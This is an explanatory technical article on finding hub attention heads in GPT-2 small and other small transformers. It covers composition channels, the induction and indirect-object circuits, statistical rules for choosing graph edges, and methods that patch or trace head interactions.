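# Finding hub attention heads in small transformers with interaction graphs

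## How attention heads read from and write to the residual stream

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most of its parts work on one position in the text at a time, but attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head in a later layer works on a vector to which earlier heads have already contributed, so it depends on them. Researchers can draw this dependence as an interaction graph, in which each head is a point and an arrow runs from an earlier head to a later one wherever the first strongly influences the second. A head with unusually many or unusually strong arrows is a hub.

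OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) is the usual test model for this work. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all, few enough to score every pair. Each head's name gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so L4H11 is head 11 in layer 4.

### The residual stream

At every position in the text, the model keeps a running vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token (the token embedding) and one for its place in the sequence (the position embedding). In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs to the running vector, and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately, adds its own. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax function converts the logits into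 probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. In this vocabulary, to write to the stream is to add a vector to it, and to read from the stream is to multiply it by a weight matrix. Nothing overwrites the stream. What a head adds stays there unless some later component happens to add a vector that cancels it. The stream that reaches any given layer is therefore a plain sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, sets out as follows for position i:

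xᵢ = token embedding + position embedding + the writes of all earlier heads and MLPs at position i

Because the residual stream is a sum, an analyst can separate out a single head's contribution and follow it. The logits are also a sum of one contribution from each component, so the same method works there.

Layer normalization complicates this a little. Before each head or MLP reads the stream, GPT-2 subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual workaround, which is to treat the standard deviation as a constant so that the remaining steps are linear and can be merged into the next weight matrix. But the standard deviation does vary, and a very large write by one head shrinks every other component's share of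 what the next head or MLP receives. An analysis of weights alone will miss this effect.

### Four weight matrices, two products

Each head has a query, a key, a value and an output matrix, written Q, K, V and O. In GPT-2 small, each matrix has 768 rows and 64 columns, where 64 is the head width. At each position i, the head computes a query Qᵀxᵢ, a key Kᵀxᵢ and a value Vᵀxᵢ, each 64 numbers long. The score for how much position i should attend to position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by 8, the square root of 64. Position i can attend only to positions up to and including i. A softmax turns the scores for position i into attention weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by O, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

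Queries and keys only ever appear multiplied together, and so do the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore collapse the four matrices into two:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ (QKᵀ) xⱼ / 8

output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (OVᵀ) xⱼ

The QK matrix, QKᵀ, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, OVᵀ, determines what it writes when it attends there. Both are 768 × 768, but each is the product of a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix, so an OV matrix responds to at most 64 independent directions in the residual stream and writes along at most 64.

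A stream of 768 dimensions has room for at most twelve 64-dimensional subspaces that do not overlap. The model has 144 heads, each with one subspace to write to and three to read from (one each for queries, keys and values), so some overlap is unavoidable. But any two heads can easily use separate subspaces and have almost no direct effect on each other, as Elhage and colleagues point out. One can check whether a given pair does by examining the weights, without running the model on any text.

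### Three channels from an earlier head to a later one

Suppose an earlier head has already written to the stream when a later head reads it. Call the earlier head's OV matrix N and the later head's QK matrix M. Split the stream into the earlier head's write, wᵢ, and everything else, rᵢ, so that xᵢ = rᵢ + wᵢ. The write has the form wᵢ = Nuᵢ, where uᵢ is the attention-weighted average of the vectors that the earlier head read. Leaving aside the division by 8, the later head's attention score multiplies out into four terms, as Wang shows:

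xᵢᵀMxⱼ = rᵢᵀMrⱼ + rᵢᵀMwⱼ + wᵢᵀMrⱼ + wᵢᵀMwⱼ

The term rᵢᵀMrⱼ does not involve the earlier head. In rᵢᵀMwⱼ, the earlier head's write is at position j, the position that may receive attention, so it enters through the key. This is the key channel, and its matrix is MN. In wᵢᵀMrⱼ, the write is at position i, the position that attends, so it enters through the query. This is the query channel, and its matrix is MᵀN. Because the softmax compares scores across positions j, a write at position i changes the attention pattern only if it raises some of those scores relative to others.

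The remaining term, wᵢᵀMwⱼ, has the earlier head on both sides. Wang proves that it does not need its own channel, because after normalization its strength can never exceed that of either the key channel or the query channel. In GPT-2 small, it is at most 0.35 times the strength of the weaker channel.

Through the value channel, the earlier head changes what the later head moves without changing its attention scores. Let P be the later head's OV matrix. When the later head attends to position j, it moves Pxⱼ, which includes Pwⱼ = PNuⱼ, the part that the earlier head brought to position j. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head, because together they behave like one head whose OV matrix is PN and whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. For example, two chained heads that each attend one token back carry information two tokens forward. Elhage and colleagues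 found that virtual heads made little difference to the predictions of the small two-layer models they studied, but suspected that larger models use them more.

Elhage and colleagues call the three channels Q-, K- and V-composition. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) call them OQ, OK and OV, for the output weights of the earlier head paired with the query, key or value weights of the later one. A single pair of heads can use all three at once. These channels are direct, but an earlier head can also affect a later one through a third head or an MLP in between. Because MLPs are nonlinear, no product of weight matrices describes a route through one.

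### The induction circuit

The standard example of one head using another's output is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models with no MLPs. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely after the next A. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", counting each word and the full stop as one token, the first "cat" is at position 2, "sat" is at position 3, and the second "cat" is at position 9.

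The circuit needs two heads. The earlier one is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it. At position 3 it reads the stream at position 2 and so writes information about "cat" into a vector that otherwise represents "sat". The later one is the induction head, which at position 9 forms a query from "cat" and compares it with the keys at every position so far. The relevant term in the expansion is r₉ᵀMw₃, where w₃ is roughly Nx₂ because the previous-token head at position 3 read only position 2. If MN produces high scores when the tokens on its two sides match, position 3 gets the highest score, because its key contains information about "cat", the token in the query. The induction head attends there, and its OV matrix copies "sat" towards the output.

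Without the previous-token head, this route fails because the key at position 3 would contain only "sat" and its position, with nothing to connect it to "cat". This is why induction heads do not form in single-layer models.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation against the weights. They had identified the induction heads by the size of their key-channel link to the previous-token head, but size doesn't indicate the link's sign, so a strong link could still penalize matching tokens. The eigenvalues of the matching matrices were overwhelmingly positive, as matching requires, and so were those of the heads' OV circuits, as copying requires. Chris Olah, a coauthor, later reported that a software bug had distorted the diagram of links between heads. The corrected diagram still shows the link from the previous-token head and adds some that the first version missed, including links to two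 of the induction heads from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

In larger models the weights are harder to interpret in this way, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head cannot pass the test by relying on which words usually follow which.

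### Indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the method, previously used on toy models, to GPT-2 small. (The communication map is by a different Wang, Richard Zhe Wang.) They studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of such prompts. Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Researchers still use the task, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), and they now also use the head classes to check methods for finding related heads.

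| Class | Heads | What they do on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Carry information about each token one position forward |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Signal, by the induction route, that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
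| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Mostly copy names, and matter chiefly when the name movers are out of action |

All three channels appear in this circuit. L2H2 and L4H11 act on the keys of the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9. The induction and duplicate-token heads act on the values of the S-inhibition heads, which in turn act on the queries of the name movers. Wang and colleagues established these links by replacing what one head sends to another with what it would have sent on a different prompt. They also looked for heads acting on the queries of the induction heads and found no significant effect, so the link to those heads runs through the keys.

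The list is an incomplete answer key. With every other head knocked out, the 26 heads retain 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would hurt the circuit and the full model by different amounts, and they found sets where the difference was nearly as large as the original preference, so something outside the list contributes. The list excludes MLPs by design, yet the model fails at the task when every MLP after the first layer is knocked out.

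### Heads as a graph

Wang and colleagues treat a model as a graph, with its components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and define a circuit as the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. An interaction graph of heads uses the same terms, with heads as its nodes. Each directed edge runs from an earlier head to a later one, and usually has a score for the strength of the link and a label for the channel. A node's in-degree is the number of edges entering it, its out-degree is the number leaving it, and its degree is their sum. A hub is a node for which one of these counts, or the total strength of the edges counted, is unusually high.

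Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot read each other's output. GPT-2 small has 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, and 144 pairs of heads for each choice. This gives 9,504 ordered pairs, or 28,512 possible edges when the three channels are counted separately. A head in layer 0 can write to 132 later heads and read from none, while a head in layer 4 can write to 84 and read from 48. Because earlier heads have more possible outgoing edges, a raw count of outgoing edges will favour them whatever the model has learned.

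The 2021 and 2022 papers each started from a behaviour of the model and traced it to a few heads. That procedure is poorly suited to finding hubs, since a head that contributes modestly to many behaviours may not stand out in any one of them. Two papers from 2026 instead start from the weights and score every pair of heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that L4H7, which belongs to none of the seven IOI classes, is among the most connected heads in the model. Wang used a general form of the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure these links, and found that L4H11 is the strongest key-side writer into all five heads that pass a behavioural test for induction. The scores were computed without any information about induction, so the weights evidently reflect at least some of the dependence that circuit work had found by hand. However, the weights show only which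 heads can pass information to each other, and two strongly connected heads may pass little on real text.

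## Choosing which pairs become edges

GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible edges, and almost all of them have nonzero scores. If every score became an edge, each head would connect to every head in every other layer. All heads in a layer would then have the same number of edges, so there could be no hubs. The researcher therefore has to choose which scores are high enough to count as edges.

The two central papers use different scores and different rules for choosing edges, so any disagreement between their graphs could come from the score or the rule. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the projection kernel (PK), which sums the squared cosines of the angles between two heads' subspaces. In GPT-2 small it runs from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they coincide. Wang uses the composition score, C. It multiplies the matrix through which the later head reads by the matrix through which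 the earlier head writes, then divides the size of the product by the product of the two matrices' sizes, where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Unlike PK, C accounts for how strongly each head uses each direction.

### Keeping the highest scores

The simplest rule is to rank the 9,504 pairs in each channel and draw the top k as edges. Yamagiwa and colleagues chose k = 20, which gives 60 edges, after comparing it with 10 and 30. To see what each graph contained, they labelled 36 of the 144 heads, using a revised version of the IOI classes with extra previous-token and induction heads.

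| Edges kept per channel | Total edges | Heads with an edge | Labelled heads among them | Edges joining two labelled heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 10 (33%) |
| 20 | 60 | 52 | 22 | 18 (30%) |
| 30 | 90 | 58 | 24 | 22 (24%) |

Only about 6% of randomly placed edges would join two labelled heads, so all three graphs capture real structure. With 10 edges per channel, L4H7 is already a hub and the key-channel links from previous-token heads to induction heads are present. Going from 20 to 30 edges per channel adds 30 edges in total but only six heads, and it crowds the diagram with middle-layer edges that are hard to interpret. The main pattern evidently doesn't depend on choosing exactly 20 edges per channel.

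Still, the reason for keeping 20 pairs per channel is legibility. The rule would draw 60 edges even for an untrained model, and it gives every channel the same quota regardless of how many strong links it has. In the k = 20 graph, 92 heads have no edges, and the graph doesn't show which of them just missed the cutoff and which are nearly isolated. It also omits all of the IOI circuit's known links into the values of the S-inhibition heads, because none of them ranks in the value channel's top 20. The only edge in that channel between two labelled heads runs from L10H0 to L11H3.

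### Comparing with random subspaces

A cutoff would be less arbitrary if it came from a null distribution, meaning the distribution of scores expected from two heads with no special relation. The obvious candidate is the distribution of scores between pairs of randomly oriented subspaces.

For PK the expected score is easy to derive. Write m for the head width, 64, and d for the width of the residual stream, 768. Turn the coordinates so that the first subspace is simply the first 64 axes. PK is then the sum of the squared entries in a 64 × 64 block of a random orthogonal matrix. Each column of that matrix has length one, so its 768 squared entries average 1/768, and the block contains 64² of them:

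expected PK = m²/d = 64²/768 ≈ 5.33

Yamagiwa and colleagues offer an analogy with boxes. Put red balls in 64 of 768 boxes at random, then put blue balls in 64 boxes chosen afresh. On average, 5.33 boxes will contain both colours. They also derive the variance:

variance of PK = 2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2)) ≈ 0.0117

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 64. The scores of 100,000 sampled pairs of random subspaces closely followed a normal curve with this mean and variance.

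The corresponding result for the composition score concerns its square. C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, with weights that sum to one, and under a random rotation each squared cosine averages 1/768. The expected C² is therefore 1/768, or about 0.0013, however a head distributes its strength among its directions. That distribution affects only the spread, for which Wang gives an exact formula. Let pₖ be the share of the reading head's total squared weight that lies along its k-th direction, and qₗ the same for the writing head. The formula then becomes:

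variance of C² = 2(Σpₖ² − 1/d)(Σqₗ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2))

The chance variance of C² is larger for heads that put most of their weight in a few directions. A pair's z-score is its C² minus the average expected by chance, 1/768, divided by the square root of this variance. It measures how many standard deviations the pair's C² is from that average.

A threshold of two standard deviations above chance keeps too many head pairs to be a useful filter. In GPT-2 small, an average of 47% of pairs pass it across the three channels, which would mean about 13,400 edges. For example, the link from L4H7 to the S-inhibition head L8H10 has a z-score of 15.7, which is ordinary here, though it would be overwhelming in most statistical tests. The median z-score among the above-chance pairs is between 15 and 18, depending on the channel.

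The 47% figure is for C², but PK has much the same problem. When Yamagiwa and colleagues compared matrices of the same type across all pairs of heads (queries with queries, keys with keys and so on), the average PK was 7.65, more than 21 standard deviations above 5.33.

But random subspaces describe an untrained model. Wang checked this on a randomly initialized network of GPT-2's shape, where only 2% of pairs lay beyond two standard deviations on each side. Training moves most pairs away from chance, so exceeding chance doesn't make a pair unusual. Raising the cutoff from 2 to 20 would be arbitrary, since the random baseline gives no reason to choose 20 over 15 or 30, and the rule would in effect be top-k again.

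The random baseline is more useful for comparing kinds of pairing. Yamagiwa and colleagues paired each of one head's four matrices with each of another's, 16 pairings in all. For each pairing, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the distribution of observed PK scores departed from the random curve. The divergence was large when an output matrix was the source and a query, key or value matrix was the target, which is reassuring because these are the three pairings through which one head can feed another. It was also large for matrices of the same type and for queries paired with keys. It was small for the rest, and smallest for a value matrix paired with an output matrix.

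However, they warn against using the random curve for significance tests. Even the value–output scores, which are closest to it, have a visibly different spread, so a test could reject chance for every pairing without showing much about how the pairings differ. They recommend building a baseline from the trained weights instead.

### Comparing with pairs of the same kind

Wang's selection rule uses a baseline of this kind, called an empirical null distribution. It compares each pair only with pairs in the same channel whose heads are the same number of layers apart. Distance matters because the contents of the residual stream change gradually with depth, so heads in nearby layers have more in common by default. GPT-2 small has eleven possible distances and three channels, which makes 33 groups of between 144 and 1,584 pairs each.

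Within each group, Wang finds the median score and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median. A pair's standing in its group is

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal curve. The next step converts z into a p-value, the probability that an ordinary pair would score at least this high:

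p = 1 − Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution lying below z.

With 9,504 pairs per channel, accepting every p-value below 0.05 would let in about 475 ordinary pairs by luck. Wang therefore controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted pairs that are really ordinary, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m = 9,504 p-values in a channel from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

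p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

and keeps the first k pairs. About m × p₍ₖ₎ ordinary pairs would fall below the cutoff by luck, and the condition holds that number to 5% of the k pairs kept. If a channel keeps 350 pairs, for example, the weakest must have a p-value of at most 0.0018, or a z of about 2.9. The actual cutoffs in GPT-2 small fall between 2.8 and 3.2.

Unlike top-k, the rule does not fix the number of edges in advance. It keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate edges, or 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, from a family of open models published with snapshots from their training, it keeps 115,164 of about 1.5 million candidates, or 7.6%.

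Using medians is essential. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, the strongest pairs inflated the estimated spread up to fivefold, and 61% of the edges disappeared. Replacing the MAD with the interquartile range, another robust measure, made little difference. It gave 987 edges, 986 of which were among the original 1,051.

The 5% guarantee assumes that the middle of each group consists of ordinary pairs and that the scores of ordinary pairs follow a normal curve out into the upper tail. If those scores are skewed upwards, more than 5% of the edges will be ordinary pairs. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish that 95% of the edges carry information. The standard is also relative to the group, so a strongly coupled pair may not become an edge if nearly every other pair in the group is strongly coupled too, even though the later head could read plenty from the earlier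 one. So a missing edge is weak evidence that two heads don't communicate.

### Coupled and avoidant pairs

The random baseline is better for describing the whole population of pairs, because it shows whether each pair's C² is above or below chance. Wang calls a pair super-coupled if its C² is at least two standard deviations above chance, and avoidant if it is at least two below. The subspaces of an avoidant pair are closer to perpendicular than random subspaces would be. The table gives the share of super-coupled pairs followed by the share of avoidant pairs, for four of the seven models in Wang's census.

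| Model | Key channel | Query channel | Value channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In all seven models, coupling is more common than avoidance on the key and query channels, though the key channel in GPT-Neo-125M is almost evenly split, with 40% coupling and 39% avoidance. On the value channel, avoidance is more common in every model. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that heads in their small models made little use of value composition.

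Wang describes the pattern as active suppression and leaves its cause open, but "suppression" may be too strong. A value matrix can read at most 64 directions. If training uses many of them for something other than earlier heads' outputs, the matrix's overlap with those outputs could fall below chance even if training never selected against it. The token embedding is one candidate, since heads in every layer read it more than chance would predict. The census can't distinguish between these explanations.

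Avoidance also looks more like a general tendency than a property of particular pairs. Wang looked for pairs that fall as far below their own group as the selected edges rise above theirs, and found only 28 in GPT-2 small, almost all on the value channel. Most value pairs are below chance, but very few are far below the rest.

In GPT-2 small, coupling is most common between heads in layers 2 to 6 and heads one to three layers later, while heads in layers 7 to 11 tend to avoid one another. Heads in layer 0 avoid those in layers 1 to 7 but couple strongly with those in layers 10 and 11.

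In Pythia-160m's training snapshots, coupling appears before avoidance. Pairs are at chance at the start of training. By step 1,000, 61% of key pairs and 73% of query pairs are super-coupled, and almost none are avoidant. By step 4,000, 17% of key pairs and 45% of value pairs are avoidant, and these shares rise to 27% and 63% by the end of training. The order is less clear on the value channel, where 7% of pairs are already avoidant at step 1,000.

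The larger Pythia-2.8B shows the same sequence more clearly. At step 1,000, 56% of its value pairs are super-coupled and none are avoidant, but in the finished model 27% are super-coupled and 50% are avoidant. Many value pairs must therefore have lost a coupling they acquired early in training.

### Whether a whole head is the right node

This gives each pair of heads a single score per channel. But a head's OV matrix can write along up to 64 directions, and two heads might communicate through only one of them.

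Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, ran into this problem when they applied the composition score to the IOI circuit. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore split each matrix by singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₀u₀v₀ᵀ + s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃u₆₃v₆₃ᵀ

Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, and its singular value s gives its strength. Scoring the pieces separately made the connections between heads much clearer. For writing to the queries of the name mover L9H9, one piece of the S-inhibition head L8H6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average piece. The duplicate-token head L3H0 reaches the values of the S-inhibition heads mainly through two pieces.

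These narrow channels affect what the model does. Merullo and colleagues measured how much more attention L9H9 pays to the correct name than to the first mention of the wrong one. Deleting the single best-matched piece from one S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although deleting it from L7H3 had little effect. Keeping only the best-matched piece in each S-inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only each head's strongest piece reduced it to 0.04.

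The direction that carries the message therefore need not be the one the head uses most strongly, which is a problem for both whole-head scores. C gives little weight to a weak direction, even if the later head reads it perfectly. PK weights all directions equally, so one shared direction among 64 is easy to miss. Two subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise random have an expected PK of 1 + 63²/767, or about 6.2. That is well above chance but below the 7.65 average for matrices of the same type, so it would hardly stand out in a trained model.

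In the key channel, however, Merullo and colleagues found no dominant piece in the link from the previous-token head L4H11 to the induction head L5H5. If that link is spread over many directions, that would help explain why Wang's whole-head scores recover the induction wiring so well. The same scores may still miss narrower query and value links.

Splitting heads into pieces has limits as a method of discovery. Merullo and colleagues could pick out much of the IOI circuit from the weights, but they started from a piece of L7H9 they already knew was important. A high score also doesn't guarantee a clear effect, even between single directions. When they searched for new writers to L9H9, they found a strong link from a piece of L8H3, a head that often attends to plausible continuations of the text, but adding that piece's output to the residual stream shifted L9H9's attention only slightly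 on average, and inconsistently across examples.

Other evidence suggests that one head can do several jobs. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into singular directions and trained a mask to switch off as many as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On the IOI task, keeping about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model.

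In the name mover L9H6, Ahmad and colleagues found one direction that separates names from actions, another that responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention, and a third that picks out the first token of the text. The evidence for these roles is mostly the tokens that activate each direction. As they acknowledge, this evidence doesn't show what each direction causes the model to do, and the singular directions may not be the units in which the model computes.

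The behavioural tests support the same conclusion. Yamagiwa and colleagues give each head a single label. They label L10H7 a negative name mover, but it also has one of the ten highest induction scores in the model, as do the name movers L9H6 and L9H9. The duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 are also among the ten heads that attend most to their own position.

One could instead make each singular direction a node. Every pair of heads would then become 64 × 64 pairs of directions, about 39 million per channel in GPT-2 small, and one would still have to choose which of them become edges. The random baseline might work better for pairs of directions, however. Wang found that it fits pairs of MLP neurons, each of which reads one direction and writes one, to within 3% of the observed spread. It is unknown whether it fits the directions inside attention heads as well.

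The choice of node matters especially for hubs. If each node is a whole head, the graph can't show whether a head with twenty outgoing edges sends one signal to twenty later heads or performs several unrelated functions, each affecting only a few of them.

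## Building the graph by intervening on a running model

An edge computed from weights means that a later head could read what an earlier one writes, but whether it does depends on the text. In the key channel, the earlier head adds rᵢᵀMNuⱼ to the later head's attention score. The matrix MN comes from the weights, but uⱼ, the average of the vectors that the earlier head has just read, comes from the text. If uⱼ has almost no component along the directions that MN amplifies, the score barely changes. Even if the scores do change modestly, a head that already puts 99% of its attention on one position will hardly respond. Wang therefore presents the communication map as showing which channels the weights permit, not which ones a particular input uses.

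Researchers measure how attention heads affect one another by changing one head's output while the model runs and recording what happens to later heads.

### From an intervention to an edge

A basic version compares two runs of the model on the same text. In the clean run, the researcher records the output of every head. In the altered run, the researcher replaces one head's output before it enters the residual stream, lets the rest of the model compute as usual, and records the outputs of the later heads again. The score of the edge from the replaced head to a later head is the change in the later head's output, averaged over many texts. One altered run gives the scores for all later heads at once, so GPT-2 small needs 132 altered runs per text, one for each head outside the last layer.

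The result depends on what replaces the head's output. Replacing it with zero can create a stream unlike any the later layers received in training. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the text. Later heads will have adjusted to that vector during training, so zeroing it may disturb them all and make the head look like a hub, even though the vector carried no information about the text. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset keeps the constant part. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review these methods in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and note that averaging makes unusual activations less likely but only partly solves the problem.

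Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output the same head produces on a second prompt. *HydraHead* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the second prompt is a minimal edit of the first that changes the right answer. For the IOI task, one could change the second "John" to a third name. The two prompts then have the same length and structure, so the intervention removes little besides the information that "John" is repeated. This narrows the edge's meaning to how much the later head depends on the earlier one for that information.

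### Direct and relayed effects

The two-run procedure can't distinguish a direct link between two heads from one that passes through other heads. In the IOI circuit, L4H11 is linked to the name mover L9H9 through the induction and S-inhibition heads. Altering L4H11 should therefore change L9H9, even if L9H9 doesn't read L4H11's output directly. The procedure measures what *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls a total effect, which includes changes passed on by other components, whereas a direct effect excludes them.

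Path patching isolates the direct effect by blocking the relays. Wang and colleagues used it to establish the links in the IOI circuit. Once the head outputs on both prompts are on record, it works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt, but give the sending head the output it had on the altered prompt and hold every other head at its original output. Record what the receiving head would compute from this stream.
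2. Run the original prompt again, changing only the receiving head, to the value just recorded. Let everything after it respond.
3. Measure the change in the logits.

Heads between the sender and the receiver can't relay the change, because the researcher has fixed their outputs. The researcher can separate the receiver's query, key and value channels by feeding the changed stream to only one of those matrices at a time. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct in their circuit.

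*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks pairs of heads using total-effect path patching, a similar procedure without the fixed outputs. The scores include effects that pass through intermediate components, so a high score does not establish that two heads communicate directly.

If A affects B and B affects C, a total-effect graph will often also have an edge from A to C. Early components have many of these extra edges because most of the model lies downstream of them, which can make them look like hubs.

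### A network study of a model in training

Rocchetti (2025), in *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, built total-effect graphs for a small model throughout its training. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the embedding also appears among the results. For each pair, Rocchetti zeroed the earlier component and compared the later component's output before and after:

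weight = 1 − cos(clean output, ablated output)

A weight of 0 means the later output kept its direction, and a weight of 1 means the new output is perpendicular to the old one. A pair becomes an edge if the cosine falls below a threshold. Rocchetti tried six thresholds between 0.1 and 1.0 and reports the most prominent components at 0.7, where an edge needs a weight above 0.3.

Rocchetti used 143 checkpoints of Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads each, and a single passage about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley. The passage breaks off at "The Durs", so the right continuation is "ley". At each checkpoint, Rocchetti counted the graph's nodes and edges and computed its density, the share of possible edges that are present. Four other measures describe individual nodes: weighted in-degree, weighted out-degree, betweenness (how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others) and closeness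 (how short its paths to the other nodes are).

The numbers of active nodes and edges and the logit for "ley" all rose quickly over roughly the first 20,000 training steps. The number of active nodes then began to fall. Both counts declined between 60,000 and 80,000 steps, around the time the logit began a slower rise. Density showed no clear trend. The edge weights grew more unequal, with a few strong links among many weak ones. Rocchetti interprets this as exploration followed by pruning and refinement.

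The set of components with the most outgoing weight, chiefly the embedding and the first MLP but also layer 0's attention, hardly changed after the first 10,000 steps. The set with the most incoming weight kept changing. Attention heads stood out at first, followed by a mixture that included L2H3 and the MLPs of layers 2 and 5, and then, after about 80,000 steps, by a new set that included heads in layer 3. The MLPs of layers 1 to 3 had high betweenness almost throughout. Closeness rose across the whole graph, and only L3H2 and L3H3 stayed near the top in closeness.

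The stable spreaders are not very surprising. Zeroing the embedding removes the identity of every token, and because Rocchetti held nothing fixed, the embedding's out-degree includes all of its indirect effects. Still, Wang's weight-only graph of GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern across layers. Layers 0 and 1 mostly contain heads that many later heads read from, while the middle and later layers mostly contain heads that read from many others.

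The changing set of receivers was found in only one model and on one passage, as Rocchetti acknowledges, and would be more interesting if it held up elsewhere. The cosine misses any change in the size of an output. The logit for "ley" is a loose measure of learning, since it can rise without "ley" becoming more probable if other logits rise too. Rocchetti did not check whether the prominent receivers were induction heads, so timing is the only evidence linking the graph's phases to the learning of induction.

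### Tracing why a head attended where it did

Ablation traces an earlier head's effects forward through the model. An analyst can also work backwards from a single instance of attention, using only the activations recorded in one run to divide the head's attention score among the components that wrote to the residual stream.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed a method of this kind. It looks for the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to the token it did. The obstacle is the softmax, which makes each attention weight depend on all the scores in a nonlinear way. In a poster on the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella replace it with a linear substitute, relative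 attention. For position i attending to position s, this is

relative attention = score(i, s) − average of score(i, j) over the other positions j

Because relative attention is linear in the scores, it splits into a sum over the singular directions of the head's QK matrix. Franco and Crovella keep the fewest directions whose contributions add up to at least the total. They then divide those contributions among the upstream components and keep the fewest components by the same rule. A few terms can reach the total because others are negative. For example, if the contributions are 3, 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the total is 4 and the two largest add up to 5.

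The subspaces were consistently small. Interventions on the signals in them changed the model's performance while leaving the direction of the residual stream almost unchanged. The method also traced attention sinks, in which heads focus their attention on a token of little relevance, to specific signals that other components write.

However, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that the linear substitute brought spurious components into the graph. Their successor method, ACC++, uses the real attention weight. Each candidate cause is one component writing along one singular direction. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the attention heads it has found, working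 back from the output. A node in the finished graph is a component at a particular token position, and an edge is a signal that helped cause a later head to attend where it did.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the average graph shrank from 205 nodes and 639 edges under the older method to 85 nodes and 154 edges. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, the number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215. Differences this large on the same task show how much a node's degree can depend on the method used to build the graph.

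Each ACC++ edge has its own direction, so one can check whether a hub sends the same signal to all the heads it feeds. But the edges explain only where heads attend, through their queries and keys, and the method does not cover the value channel.

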